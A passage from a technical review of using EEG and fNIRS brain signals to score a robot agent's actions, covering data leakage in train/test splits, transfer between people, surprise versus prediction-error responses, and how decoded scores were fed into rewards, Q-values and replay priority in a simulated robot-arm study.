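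The near-zero scores on new people fit both explanations. A regressor that only recognizes moments from its training data would fail on a new person's recording, which contains none of those moments. But a regressor that has learned a real brain response would also fail if that response differs between people, for instance if a mistake raises a channel's reading in one person and lowers it in another. The second case would be much more promising, because a system could learn each user's response during a calibration session.

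The researchers could separate the two explanations by holding out whole attempts by people who are in the training set. The training data would then include other attempts by the same person, but no windows from the attempt being tested. If R² stayed near 0.77, leakage from neighboring windows could not explain the score, and a person-specific signal would be much more plausible. If R² fell to near zero, leakage would explain most of the original score. The existing recordings should be enough for this test. Holding out whole sessions would require new data, because each participant came only once. A second session would show whether a person-specific signal lasts until another day.

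### How much a bad split can add

Auditory attention decoding uses brain recordings to work out which of several talkers a person is listening to. Recent studies reported EEG decoders that do this with 95 to 97 percent accuracy from one second of data. *CoupleFlow* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) attributes these scores largely to taking training and test windows from the same trial, and to eye movements toward the talker. It cites a 2024 experiment by Rotaru and colleagues in which accuracy dropped to near chance when training and test data came from different trials. *CoupleFlow* also reports that the EEG in one widely used dataset did not line up with the audio at any time offset, so a high score on that dataset can't reflect how the brain tracks speech.

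*NEUROTOKEN* (2026) traces such errors to specific lines of published code. One program tunes its filters on the labels of all eight of a participant's trials before it splits the data. Another cuts each continuous trial into training, validation and test portions, so every test window shares its talker, story and session with training windows. In other cases, the validation windows overlap with training windows, which makes the validation data too similar to the training data to reveal when a model has started memorizing.

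Leakage also distorts comparisons between models. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* tested four classifiers on three EEG datasets from memory tasks. The classifiers that adapt most closely to their training data tended to score highest when the split ignored how the data was grouped in time. With stricter splits they did no better than the others, and sometimes significantly worse. This is relevant to the first Tufts study, where random forests and k-nearest neighbors, which can both fit their training data very closely, generally gave the best regressions.

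A split can leak a person's identity even if no windows overlap. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 30 people, each assigned to one of two classes and contributing 20 EEG-like segments. The classifier was right 97 percent of the time when segments were split at random, but only 71 percent when the test held out one person at a time. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* lists similar cases in brain scans, voice recordings and smartphone motion data.

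Better splitting doesn't help if the classes differ in some irrelevant way. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) examined a dataset in which 14 people imagined saying either whole words or single speech sounds. A decoder could tell words from sounds with a score of 0.84, so it could appear to decode any contrast in which one class contained more words. One imagined-speech effect was statistically significant at 2.9 percentage points above chance, but it disappeared when the analysis included only the single sounds. A robot experiment has the same problem if, for example, failed attempts usually last longer than successful ones.

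fNIRS research has similar problems. *Benchmarking framework for machine learning classification from fNIRS data* lists overlap between training and test sets, including overlap from sliding windows, among the common flaws in published work. Khan, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification*, tested the effect directly with 38 people who did memory tasks in a driving simulator. Overlapping windows gave the highest accuracy when the researchers split the data at random. When they tested on new people, accuracy dropped substantially and windows without overlap did better.

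The effect was small in *fNIRSAtlas* (Mäkelä and Ruotsalo, 2026), which compared two ways of testing on the same person, shuffling the segments of a recording and keeping neighboring segments together. Average accuracy over ten models was 59.9 percent with shuffling and 58.6 percent with neighboring segments kept together. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo had chosen segment lengths to avoid overlap, so their result suggests that slow drift alone adds little to accuracy in typical fNIRS experiments, but it is much weaker evidence about windows that share 83 percent of their data.

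### How well decoders transfer between people

fNIRSAtlas is also the broadest current test of transfer between people. It combines 23 classification tasks from 19 public data collections, with 375 participants in total. The best model for new people averaged 57.8 percent, and the best model trained and tested on the same person averaged 64.9 percent. These averages mix tasks with two, three and four classes, so individual tasks are more informative. The table shows the accuracy of the best model for each task, which flatters the results slightly because the winner is known only afterward.

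| Task | Chance | New people | Same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right finger tapping (one collection) | 50% | 83% | 84% |
| Mental arithmetic or baseline (four collections) | 50% | 68–87% | 79–99% |
| Tufts workload data, four difficulty levels | 25% | 35% | 29% |
| Emotional perception, four types | 25% | 27% | 35% |
| Emotional imagery, four types | 25% | 27% | 25% |

Decoders can clearly transfer to new people when a task produces a strong and similar response in everyone. Mental arithmetic is encouraging for the Tufts robot study because it activates the prefrontal cortex, the area under the headband. But doing arithmetic differs from resting much more than watching a robot do well differs from watching it do badly. The emotion tasks may be closer to a viewer's reaction to a failing robot, and on those tasks the decoders barely beat chance for new people. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo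 left out gaming and driving, so the benchmark has no task much like watching Lunar Lander.

Scores on the Tufts HCI Lab workload data were low even though that dataset has many more participants than the robot study. The benchmark used 40-second segments of the data. Models trained on a single person did worse than models tested on new people, probably because each person contributed only 16 segments, four per workload level. With so little data per person, a decoder trained on other people's recordings can be more useful than a personal one.

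In the driving study by Khan and colleagues, a decoder scored 56 percent at distinguishing three levels of workload in new people, well above the 33 percent expected by chance. But this was the highest score from many combinations of window length, features and training settings.

Alavi and Williamson tested their EEG attention decoder on listeners and speech that were both absent from the training data. It beat a simpler linear decoder by 2 to 8.3 percentage points on most datasets, but on one dataset neither decoder transferred to new listeners.

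Santaniello and colleagues suggest using deep learning and domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to a new kind of data, to improve transfer. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo's benchmark gives only limited support for deep learning. A small neural network did best on new people, but not significantly better than linear discriminant analysis, and the more complex networks did worse. By contrast, 26 of 32 deep learning studies in an earlier review of fNIRS research had claimed to beat traditional methods. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo did not test domain adaptation or fine-tuning, so these may still help.

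### Averages and single trials

R² also depends on whether researchers compute it from single responses or from averages. Suppose the suboptimality of an agent's actions has a variance of 1, and the recorded signal equals the suboptimality plus independent noise with a variance of 9. For single responses, R² is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. Averaging 100 responses to equally suboptimal actions reduces the noise variance to 9/100 = 0.09 and raises R² to 1/1.09, or about 0.92, without any change in the brain response or the decoder.

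The R² values from Zander and colleagues, 0.76 for decoder output against jump angle and 0.33 for the voltage peak, describe averages over many jumps. The response curve from Iwane and colleagues also shows averages, but their classification accuracies are for single trials. The Tufts values seem to be for single windows, because Santaniello and colleagues describe no averaging over windows. The EEG value of 0.76 and the fNIRS value of 0.77 therefore measure different things. The EEG value shows that the average response is graded, but it is little evidence about any one jump. The fNIRS value would be impressive for individual windows if it holds up on new attempts.

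A decoder with a single-trial R² of 0.10 may be good enough for comparing two finished robots, because you can average over hundreds of actions. An agent that has to learn from a single mistake, such as dropping a cube, needs a decoder with much better single-trial performance.

Averaging also works this well only if the noise is independent. Ten overlapping windows share most of their noise, so averaging them helps far less than averaging ten separate attempts.

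### A test protocol

A convincing test of a decoder would use three kinds of split.

| What researchers hold out | What a good score would show |
|---|---|
| Whole attempts | The decoder doesn't rely on overlapping windows |
| Whole sessions | A person's response lasts across days and headband fittings |
| Whole people | The decoder works for a new user without calibration |

For fNIRS, researchers should also leave a gap between training and test data. The blood response takes about 16 seconds to fade, so the signal at the start of one attempt still contains the response to the end of the previous one. In a task of 2 to 5 minutes, these gaps would remove much of the data, which is a good reason to record for longer.

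Every step that learns from data, including the choice of features and window length, has to use only the training set. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) gives the same advice about feature selection and recommends splitting the data by session, block or subject. *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy* recommends keeping all segments from one trial on the same side of the split.

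#### Shifted labels

Researchers also need to know what score the decoder would get if the signal had nothing to do with the agent's mistakes. Ordinary significance tests are unreliable here because fNIRS signals change slowly, and two slow signals often rise and fall together by chance. *Characterization and correction of the false-discovery rates in resting state connectivity* compared recordings from different people at different times, which should be unrelated. Between 70 and 80 percent of the pairs were significantly correlated at the usual 5 percent level.

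To check whether a decoder is recognizing moments or people instead of reactions to mistakes, researchers can slide each person's labels along the recording by, say, 30 seconds, move the labels that fall off the end to the beginning, and train and test the decoder again. The shifted labels vary as slowly as before and have the same average for each person, but they no longer match the brain's responses. A decoder that recognizes moments or people would still score well. If the regressors got an R² of 0.77 with the real labels and 0.70 with shifted ones, very little of the score would come from reactions to mistakes. Researchers should try many shifts, because one shift might happen to line up one failure with another. Shifting is better than shuffling the labels at random, which destroys their slow variation and makes chance performance look worse than it is.

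In a similar test with EEG, Alavi and Williamson shifted the recording by at least 2 seconds relative to the speech or replaced it with one from another trial. Their decoder performed at chance in both cases. An fNIRS test needs a shift longer than the 16-second response.

Another test used only brain data from before each sound, which can't contain a response to that sound. On a dataset of magnetic brain recordings, the decoder still scored 82.3 percent, which suggests that the speech material itself made the task easier. A similar test for a robot arm would try to predict failures from windows of data that end just before the software makes the arm fail. The software triggers failures at random, so a decoder that can predict them from this earlier data must be using something other than the viewer's reaction.

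#### Baselines without brain data

Some of a decoder's score may come from patterns that are predictable without brain data. In the Tufts passive tasks, once the agent began to fail, it kept failing until the attempt ended, so failure was more common late in an attempt. If every attempt began to fail at a uniformly random moment, with a label of 0 before it and 1 after, a model given only the fraction of the attempt that has passed would predict that fraction, such as 0.1 after a tenth of the attempt. Its predictions would have a variance of 1/12 and the labels a variance of 1/4, so its R² would be 1/3. A decoder could reach the same score using a brain signal that drifts steadily during each attempt.

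The researchers computed the Tufts label from the agent's state and action, so a model that sees both in full could in principle reproduce it exactly, and no brain decoder could beat that model. Simpler baselines, such as elapsed time, the arm's speed, or a few features of the screen image, are more informative. Researchers could add the brain signal to such a baseline and check whether predictions for held-out attempts improve. In van Elburg and colleagues' driving experiment, skin conductance did not improve on predictions from the car's movements.

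#### Head movement and scalp blood flow

Infrared light passes through the scalp on its way to the brain, so fNIRS also picks up blood flow there. *Best practices for fNIRS publications* cautions that physical activity or emotion can change scalp blood flow in ways that improve decoding accuracy during an experiment but drastically reduce it elsewhere. The Tufts group used a probe designed to suppress signals from the scalp and from movement, which should reduce the problem.

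To find out how much signal from movement and the scalp remains in the data, researchers could add a motion sensor and a light detector placed so close to the light source that it measures mostly scalp. If a decoder trained only on these two signals does as well as the full decoder, the full decoder's score is not evidence of a brain response. This check matters most in active tasks, where people move their hands and may tense up when the game gets difficult.

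#### Calibration from small errors to large ones

A single R² can hide large prediction errors at the ends of the scale. A regressor trained to minimize squared error keeps its predictions near the mean. In the example with a noise variance of 9, the best prediction for a single action lies only a tenth as far from the mean as the signal does, so an action 3 units worse than average gets a prediction of just 0.3 above average. With an R² of 0.77, the prediction would be about 2.3 above average, so even a good decoder underestimates how bad the worst actions are.

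Researchers can reveal this by grouping the test actions by their true error, from negligible to disastrous, and comparing the average predicted error with the average true error in each group. They should also report R² separately for when the agent is succeeding and when it is failing. They should say how many separate attempts the worst group contains, because a hundred windows of disastrous behavior may all come from the same dropped cube.

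## What the signal responds to besides suboptimality

A decoder can predict accurately for new attempts and new people without responding to suboptimality itself. If every bad action in an experiment was also surprising, a decoder that detects only surprise will do well on any test data from that experiment, but it will make mistakes when an agent does something surprising and good. Bad actions may also be easier to notice than good ones, more demanding to deal with, or jerkier, and a decoder could learn to detect any of these differences instead.

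### Bad news or just a surprise

Most of the evidence about surprise comes from experiments in which people make a choice and then learn whether they won or lost money. Between about 200 and 350 milliseconds after the result appears, the voltage over the front and center of the scalp is more negative for bad results than for good ones. This difference is called the feedback-related negativity (FRN). It closely resembles the early dip that follows a person's own mistake, and *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* cites evidence that both come from the same brain region.

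Holroyd and Coles proposed in 2002 that the FRN reflects the reward prediction error, which is the reward a person gets minus the reward they expected. If someone expects 5 points, getting 10 gives an error of +5 and getting 0 gives an error of −5. Other researchers think it reflects surprise, the unsigned prediction error, which is 5 in both cases. A decoder could use a signed response to tell unexpected successes from unexpected failures, but would score both as errors if the response were unsigned.

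The two theories predict different voltages. If the response is signed, the voltages after good and bad outcomes should differ more when the outcomes are large or unlikely. If it is unsigned, a large or unlikely outcome should shift the voltage by the same amount whether it is good or bad.

*A neural reward prediction error revealed by a meta-analysis of ERPs* (Sambrook and Goslin, 2015) tested these predictions on 55 datasets. Earlier researchers had measured the FRN in so many ways that their reported effects were hard to compare, so Sambrook and Goslin remeasured all the voltage curves in the same way.

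| Outcomes | Average difference between good and bad |
|---|---|
| Small amounts | 1.52 microvolts |
| Large amounts | 2.20 microvolts |
| Likely | 1.56 microvolts |
| Unlikely | 3.10 microvolts |

The difference grew with both amount and unlikelihood, which supports Holroyd and Coles. But large or unlikely outcomes also shifted the voltage whether they were good or bad, and these surprise effects were about twice as large as the signed ones. They peaked later, at 322 milliseconds for amount and 426 for likelihood. Sambrook and Goslin think they may belong to a separate wave, the P300, which is larger after rare or important events.

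Which wave the surprise effect belongs to matters little for decoding. Zander and colleagues' decoder used a time window long enough to cover both waves. In most laboratory studies, robots make mistakes in only a minority of trials, so a decoder can separate errors from correct actions partly by detecting that something rare has happened.

The signed effect also depended on how much control people had over the outcome. It averaged 2.47 microvolts when they could apply a rule they knew, 0.88 when they were guessing, and only 0.07 when they had nothing meaningful to do before the result appeared. The signal could therefore be weak for decoders that rely on people watching a robot. However, only five datasets tested people who had nothing meaningful to do, and Sambrook and Goslin excluded experiments in which people watched someone else perform. They also point out that people with less control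 were probably less involved in the task.

### The case for surprise, and a reply

Several experiments found similar responses to good and bad surprises. *Event-related potential studies of outcome processing and feedback-guided learning* describes one by Oliveira and colleagues, in which positive and negative feedback produced an equally large FRN when it contradicted people's expectations. *Differential effects of social feedback valence and self-relevance on brain responses* reports the same pattern for unexpected judgments from other people.

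The review that describes Oliveira's experiment also explains how a surprise response can look signed. Many researchers analyze only the difference in voltage between good and bad outcomes. Suppose expected outcomes leave the voltage at 0, while an unexpected loss lowers it by 4 microvolts and an unexpected win lowers it by 2. The difference between losses and wins then grows from 0 to 2 microvolts, as the signed theory predicts, even though both unexpected outcomes lowered the voltage.

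Talmi, Atkinson and El-Deredy (2013) argue for the surprise account in *The Feedback-Related Negativity Signals Salience Prediction Errors, Not Reward Prediction Errors*. They found that unexpected physical punishment produced the kind of response that the signed theory predicts only for unexpected rewards. Sambrook and Goslin object that this response was measured at about 220 milliseconds, before the signed effect appears. In their own data, the signed effect of amount lasted from 240 to 341 milliseconds. The choice of measure also matters, according to *The impact of emotional feedback in learning easy and difficult tasks*, because the average voltage in a time window behaves like a signed error, while the height from one peak to the next depends on how unexpected the feedback was.

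Gao, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue for the signed theory in *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues*. A signed prediction error should move to an earlier moment as people learn. At first a reward is unexpected, so the response follows the reward. Once people know that a symbol leads to a reward, the response should follow the symbol instead, because that is when they find out a reward is coming.

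In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, 73 adults chose between symbols over 240 trials, and the better symbol in each pair was correct 70 or 80 percent of the time. In the first half, positive feedback produced a clear positive response. In the second half, this response disappeared, and a similar one followed the appearance of the symbols. The response to negative feedback barely changed. Gao and colleagues argue that a response to surprise alone should have changed for both kinds of feedback.

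Surprise could also explain why the response to positive feedback faded, since correct answers became routine. The theory predicts a faster shift in people who learn quickly, but the response to the symbols changed more in slow learners. Gao and colleagues suggest that the fast learners' response had already shifted early in the first half.

If the response moves to an earlier event as a viewer learns, a neural score could change even when the robot's behavior does not. For example, a viewer who has learned how a robot arm works may react when the gripper lines up with the cube and hardly at all when the cube reaches the goal, which would change the score for the delivery.

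These results suggest that the brain produces both kinds of response within a few hundred milliseconds of each other. *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* found both in a single dataset, at least when feedback came immediately. The one a decoder uses will depend on how its training data was collected.

### Expecting an error is different from wanting one

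Zander and colleagues describe their signal as a response to violated expectations. Whether this means their decoder detects surprise rather than suboptimality depends on what people were expecting.

The cursor moved at random while the researchers collected training data. From an inner node on the diagonal leading to the target, one of the eight possible jumps went straight toward the target, while three went at least 135° away from it. If people had based their expectations on frequency, the direct jumps should have surprised them more than the jumps away. A decoder trained on that pattern would have learned to treat surprise as a sign of a correct jump. It should then have done worse once the cursor improved and direct jumps became common, but the decoder guided the cursor well.

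Zander and colleagues suggest that participants kept predicting a move toward the target, the only appropriate move. If so, "expected" meant something close to "what ought to happen", and violating that expectation is much closer to suboptimality than rarity is. But participants had to judge every jump, which may have kept the goal in their minds. Someone who watches a robot without having to judge it may base their predictions on what the robot usually does.

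A virtual reality experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, Pezzetta and colleagues showed people everyday actions that sometimes went wrong. Errors produced a larger response than correct actions even when errors were more common, possibly because people generally expect simple everyday actions to succeed. They may have less firm expectations about an unfamiliar robot.

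### Noticing an error and being sure of it

Most error responses are weak when the viewer doesn't notice that an action is bad. The evidence is clearest for the Pe, the later part of the error response. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* (Kirschner, Humann and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies in which the Pe appeared only when people were aware of their mistake. Its timing also follows when they report the mistake. The earlier dip depended on awareness in some studies, but in others it was just as large for errors that people missed.

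The Pe therefore gives a decoder information about whether the person consciously noticed the error. It also grows with their confidence that they made one, which may not match how serious the error is. A viewer may be certain that the arm set the cube down just outside the marked spot, but only vaguely doubt an off-center grip that will soon make the arm drop the cube.

People can be partly aware of a mistake. Some of the people in Liu and colleagues' experiment who said they hadn't noticed a rotation may have half noticed it, which would explain the small Pe they still produced. Kirschner and colleagues warn of this problem in experiments where people press a button only when they notice a mistake, because someone who is unsure may not press it.

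Recognizing an error also takes time. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes experiments by Rabbitt and colleagues in which people made quick choices. People were worse at catching their mistakes when the researchers showed the stimulus only briefly, or when the next one came soon after their response. Apparently the brain goes on processing the evidence after the choice, which reveals the mistake.

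When a robot arm makes several moves a second, the viewer has to evaluate one move while watching the next, so a fast robot may get lower scores than a slow one that makes the same mistakes. This is an extrapolation from experiments on people's own simple choices. Yeung and Summerfield doubt that the findings extend to continuous actions such as steering a bicycle around a bend.

People who control the agent often know that they have pressed the wrong button before the result appears. *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* raises the question of whether the FRN depends on the size of the error or only on the part the person had not predicted. If it depends only on the unpredicted part, a large mistake might produce only a small response when its result appears.

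### Concentration and boredom

fNIRS decoders have a different problem. The prefrontal cortex helps people hold information in mind and control their attention, so its blood flow rises when a task makes heavier demands on these abilities. A decoder of robot performance may therefore be estimating mental workload.

Mental effort is easy to confuse with an action's distance from optimal when a person is in control. A hard moment in Lunar Lander demands more concentration and also causes more mistakes, so effort and distance rise together. But if a skilled player rescues a spinning spacecraft with perfect thrusts and a bored player lets one drift off course, a decoder that measures effort would score the rescue as worse because it took more concentration.

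In a passive task, a viewer may become more attentive when the arm starts to fail, or may give up on the attempt and think about something else. If viewers differ in this, it could help explain why the Tufts decoders did not transfer to new people.

*Prefrontal Neural Activity When Feedback Is Not Relevant to Adjust Performance* reports that negative feedback activates several prefrontal regions in experiments that scan blood oxygenation throughout the brain. However, these regions differ considerably between studies, and some studies found the opposite pattern. Positive feedback most consistently activates the striatum, which is too deep for fNIRS to reach through the forehead. The anterior cingulate cortex, the most likely source of the FRN, is also too deep. A headband is therefore unlikely to record a prediction error at its source, and more likely to record what follows from it, such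 as renewed attention or an effort to work out what went wrong.

Mood may also affect the signal. In *Emotional Context Modulates Neural Prediction‐Error Encoding*, the size of the prediction error predicted the EEG response in an emotionally neutral condition, but not significantly in a positive or negative one. A viewer irritated after half an hour of failures may respond differently than at the start.

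The Tufts participants rated their workload only once per task, so their ratings can't show whether it rose during failures. Researchers could check this by having the same people do a memory task while wearing the headband, training a workload decoder on that recording, and applying it to the robot task. If the workload decoder predicts the robot's failures about as well as the original decoder, the original is probably measuring workload.

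### Jerky movements

In the Tufts robot task, one kind of failure came from random noise in the arm's joints. Noise tends to produce actions unlike anything the near-optimal policies would choose, so the highest labels probably went to some of the jerkiest movements. A decoder could therefore score well by detecting that the viewer had just seen a sudden movement.

The headband doesn't cover the visual areas at the back of the head, but sudden motion can affect its signal indirectly, because it attracts attention and may make a viewer frown or raise their eyebrows, which moves the skin under the sensors. Sudden motion affects EEG more directly, because any abrupt change on a screen produces a visual response within the time window that most decoders use.

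The existing recordings could help settle this, because the arm also failed by moving smoothly to the wrong place. Researchers could train a decoder on the noisy failures and test it on the smooth ones. If it detected the smooth failures better than chance, sudden motion could not be the whole explanation. If it did no better than chance, sudden motion would be a likely explanation, although the decoder might also fail because viewers take longer to notice a smooth failure.

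This objection applies much less to the cursor experiment by Zander and colleagues. The target could be in any of the four corners, so the same jump to the upper left was right on one grid and wrong on another.

### What the viewer doesn't know

A person's brain can respond to an action as an error only if the person believes, at some level, that it is one. Suppose a robot arm has picked up a cube, but its wrist can't turn far enough to place the cube on the goal. The best action is to set the cube down and grip it from the other side. To a viewer who doesn't know about the wrist, the arm seems to put the cube down in the wrong place for no reason.

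The table shows what would happen if the neural score were high whenever the viewer did not expect an action.

| | Viewer expects it | Viewer doesn't expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Good action | Arm carries the cube to the goal. Low score, correct. | Arm sets the cube down to change its grip. High score, wrong. |
| Bad action | Arm drops the cube, as it did the last three times. Low score, wrong. | Arm drops the cube after many successes. High score, correct. |

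A signed response would not necessarily fix the low score for the expected drop, because a viewer who already expects a bad outcome isn't disappointed by it. *Relative Changes from Prior Reward Contingencies Can Constrain Brain Correlates* found a clear difference between responses to wins and losses when people expected good outcomes, but no significant difference when they expected bad ones. The virtual reality experiment is more encouraging, since the response to errors was still distinct when errors were frequent.

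The change of grip is a more serious problem. If an unexpected action is obviously good, such as a clever shortcut, a signed response would correctly give it a low score. But if the viewer doesn't understand why the action is good, it looks like a mistake, and both signed and unsigned responses would give it a high score. The viewer may realize their error when the cube reaches the goal, but the decoder will already have scored the action. Better sensors would not help, because they would still be recording the viewer's mistaken belief.

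This problem gets worse as the agent improves. Suppose a beginner agent takes 100 actions, of which 60 are good and 40 are bad. The score is high for 2 good actions that the viewer doesn't understand and 30 bad ones that the viewer didn't expect, so 94 percent of the high-scoring actions are bad. After training, 98 of the agent's 100 actions are good. The score is now high for 10 good actions that the viewer doesn't understand and the 2 bad ones, which the viewer didn't expect. Only 17 percent of the high-scoring actions are bad, even though the decoder and the viewer haven't changed. An agent trained on this score would mostly learn to avoid good actions that people don't understand.

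### Whether knowledge changes the response

There is little direct evidence on how experts' and beginners' brains respond to the same agent, but learning experiments show that the response depends on what a person knows. Gao and colleagues used the same symbols throughout, and the symbols produced the positive response only after people had learned what they meant.

Dück, Overmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, recorded 236 people in a task with two choices per trial. The first choice usually led to one particular set of options but occasionally to another, and the second choice led to a win or a loss. How the FRN varied with the prediction error depended on whether the first choice had led to its usual set of options. They interpret this as a sign that people judged the result using a mental model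 of how the task worked.

It may therefore help to use viewers who know the task well, but explaining the robot's strategy to viewers might not be enough. Sambrook and Goslin describe an experiment by Walsh and Anderson in which some participants learned in advance which choices were likely to pay off. They acted on this information immediately, but their FRN changed only gradually, at the same rate as in people who had received no instructions. Other experiments found that the FRN followed people's stated predictions, so the question is open. A viewer who has just heard about the wrist joint might understand the change of grip and still produce an error response to it.

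### Experiments that could separate the causes

The simplest way to separate surprise from suboptimality is to vary how often the agent fails. The arm could make errors in 20 percent of trials in one block and 80 percent in another. A score that follows suboptimality should be higher for bad actions in both blocks. If the score follows rarity, it should be higher for the rare good actions in the second block, and a decoder trained on the first block should do worse than chance on the second. Participants may go on expecting success even when failure is common, so researchers should also ask them what they expect the arm to do next.

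To rule out motion as the cause of a response, researchers can show the same movement with the goal in different places. If the arm carries a cube to the left, the movement is correct when the marked spot is on the left and wrong when it is on the right. The two scenes look nearly identical, so a difference in the response must come mainly from how the viewer judges the movement.

A third experiment would test whether the score depends on what the viewer knows about the arm. Half the participants could practice controlling an arm with a stiff wrist, and the other half an arm that turns freely. Both groups would then watch the stiff arm set the cube down and change its grip. If only the group that practiced with the freely turning arm produced an error response, the score would depend on that knowledge. Practice is preferable to an explanation because of Walsh and Anderson's result.

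Researchers should also collect ratings from the people whose brains they record. After some actions, participants could rate how good the action was, how much it surprised them and how hard they were concentrating. If the neural score matched a person's quality ratings but not the task's label, the decoder would be measuring that person's judgment correctly, but the judgment would be wrong. If the score matched neither but followed the surprise ratings, the decoder would be measuring surprise rather than the quality of the action.

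*Altered Reward Processing in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* uses a statistical model that separates several of these possibilities. In a simplified form, it is

response = b₀ + b₁ × badness + b₂ × surprise + b₃ × badness × surprise

where badness is 1 for a bad outcome and −1 for a good one. A pure surprise response would appear in b₂, because surprise would then have the same effect on good and bad outcomes. A signed prediction error would appear in b₃, because surprise would have opposite effects on them. A response that distinguishes good from bad regardless of expectation, which *Early Salience Signals Predict Interindividual Asymmetry in Decision Accuracy* describes as a third view of the FRN, would appear in b₁.

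This model can't reliably separate the effects of surprise and suboptimality if nearly all bad actions are surprising and nearly all good ones are not, because the data contain too few expected bad actions and surprising good ones. Adjusting for surprise can also remove part of the signal that researchers want, since a viewer may be surprised because the action was bad. An experiment that includes many expected bad actions and many surprising good ones avoids both problems.

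## Using the decoded score to train an agent

Researchers can use a neural score to change an agent's reward, to change its estimate of how good an action is, or to choose which past experiences it trains on again. The method they use affects how much an accurate score improves training and how much an inaccurate one harms it.

### Reward, Q-value and replay priority

Many learning algorithms store every step as an experience, which contains the state, the action, the reward r and the next state. The agent later replays batches of these experiences to improve its estimate of Q(s,a), the return it expects after taking action a in state s. For each experience it computes a target:

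target = r + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

It then moves its estimate part of the way toward the target. The difference between the target and the current estimate is the temporal-difference (TD) error.

The arm holds a cube three moves from the goal, where each move loses 1 point and delivery earns 10. If the arm swings the wrong way, it loses 1 point and can still earn 6, so without discounting the target is −1 + 6 = 5. If a decoder correctly scores the swing as 2 points worse than the best action, that score can change either the reward or the Q-value. Changing the reward lowers r from −1 to −3, so the target becomes −3 + 6 = 3. To change the Q-value, the program computes the usual target of 5 and then subtracts 2, which also gives 3.

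If the score changes the replay priority, the target stays at 5 but the agent replays the swing more often. Prioritized replay normally favors experiences with a large TD error. If the swing and two other experiences each have a priority of 1, the swing makes up a third of replays. Raising its priority to 3 increases its share to three fifths.

Errors in the decoded score do the least damage when the score only sets which experiences the agent replays most often. The agent then spends training time on less useful experiences, but the learning target for each one is unchanged. If the score is used in the reward or the Q-value, the agent learns a wrong value from an error, and the error spreads to earlier states because their targets include that value.

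For this kind of target, adding an amount n to the reward is the same as adding it to the Q-value, since (r + n) + γV = (r + γV) + n, where V is the estimated value of the next state. If only one of them works in an experiment, either the amounts differed or the program also uses the reward somewhere else.

### How the Tufts group trained a simulated arm

In July 2026, Santaniello and colleagues compared all three methods on the cube task. They used existing fNIRS recordings from 21 people who had watched the arm, controlled it or both, with at least 13 people in each condition. The new agent learned from the stored steps of those earlier sessions and a decoder's score for each step, without anyone watching it learn.

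The agent used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous movements. One neural network, the critic, estimates Q-values, and another, the actor, learns to choose the actions with the highest estimates. The agent also used hindsight experience replay. If the arm leaves the cube in the wrong place, this method also replays the attempt as if that place had been the goal, so the agent can learn from failures.

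The agent started untrained and practiced in the simulation until its success rate reached a chosen checkpoint. It then learned from all the recorded steps before going back to the simulation. A baseline agent received the same steps without the scores, so the extra data can't explain why other agents did better.

For decoders that predict a class, Santaniello and colleagues used this formula:

n = (x + c × μ[ŷ]) × β

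Here x is the quantity to change (the reward, the Q-value or the priority), ŷ is the predicted class, and c is the decoder's confidence in that class. μ[ŷ] is the expected value of x for actions in that class, and β sets the overall scale. For the continuous decoder, c is 1 minus the predicted action distance, which is treated as the probability that the action was near-optimal. It can be a probability only if the distances lie between 0 and 1.

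Suppose an action has a Q-value target of −10, and the average Q-value is −8 for optimal actions and −30 for suboptimal ones. With β = 1, if the decoder predicts "optimal" with a confidence of 0.7, the target becomes −10 + 0.7 × (−8) = −15.6. If it predicts "suboptimal" with the same confidence, the target becomes −10 + 0.7 × (−30) = −31. The agent therefore learns to prefer actions that the decoder classifies as optimal.

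When Q-values are negative, as they are in tasks that subtract a point for every step, the formula makes an action look worse as the decoder becomes more confident that the action is optimal. If that confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the target falls from −15.6 to −17.2.

### Which changes helped

Santaniello and colleagues tested each agent on 25 attempts after every 10,000 training steps, and averaged each learning curve over five training runs. Agents learned best when the score changed the Q-value, either alone or together with the reward and the priority. Changing only the priority gave a modest but consistent improvement over the baseline, and changing only the reward made little or no difference.

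The paper suggests that changing the Q-values worked best because they influence the policy most directly. But adding the same amount to the reward would have had the same effect, so the size of the change is a more likely explanation. Suppose the average reward is −0.9 for optimal actions and −1.0 for suboptimal ones. At a confidence of 0.7, the formula then separates the two classes by only 0.07 points in the reward, compared with 15.4 points in the Q-value example. Researchers could test this explanation by adding equal amounts to the reward and the Q-values.

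Hindsight replay is another possible explanation. When it substitutes a new goal, it also recalculates the reward, which could erase a change the program made earlier. Santaniello and colleagues don't describe the order of these steps.

A score that was correct for the original goal can also be wrong for a substitute goal. Suppose the arm carries the cube smoothly to the wrong place, and the viewer's brain response leads to a bad score. Hindsight replay then treats that place as the goal, which makes the movement correct. If the experience keeps its bad score, the agent learns to avoid an action that is good for the new goal.

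The best type of decoder depended on the recordings:

| Recordings | Best results | Weaker results |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Continuous for Q-values; continuous and two-class about equal elsewhere | Three-class, though usually above the baseline |
| Controlling | Two-class and three-class | Continuous, slightly above the baseline and only with all three changes combined |
| Both pooled | Two-class | Three-class and continuous, with modest gains in some conditions |

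The continuous decoder's poor result with people who controlled the arm is surprising because Santaniello and colleagues reported slightly higher R² values for active tasks than for passive ones in their AAAI paper. They now suggest that errors accumulate when inexperienced people steer, which makes a score based on error harder to learn from. The label could also contribute, since a large action distance may have little effect on task performance.

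When the score changed only the replay priority of experiences, the type of decoder hardly mattered. Sorting experiences into good and bad may be enough to decide what to replay.

Agents learned fastest from the recordings of people who had watched the arm. Santaniello and colleagues attribute this to the arm's behavior, since about half of its actions in those recordings were optimal, whereas people who steered the arm often failed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which task produces the better brain signal.

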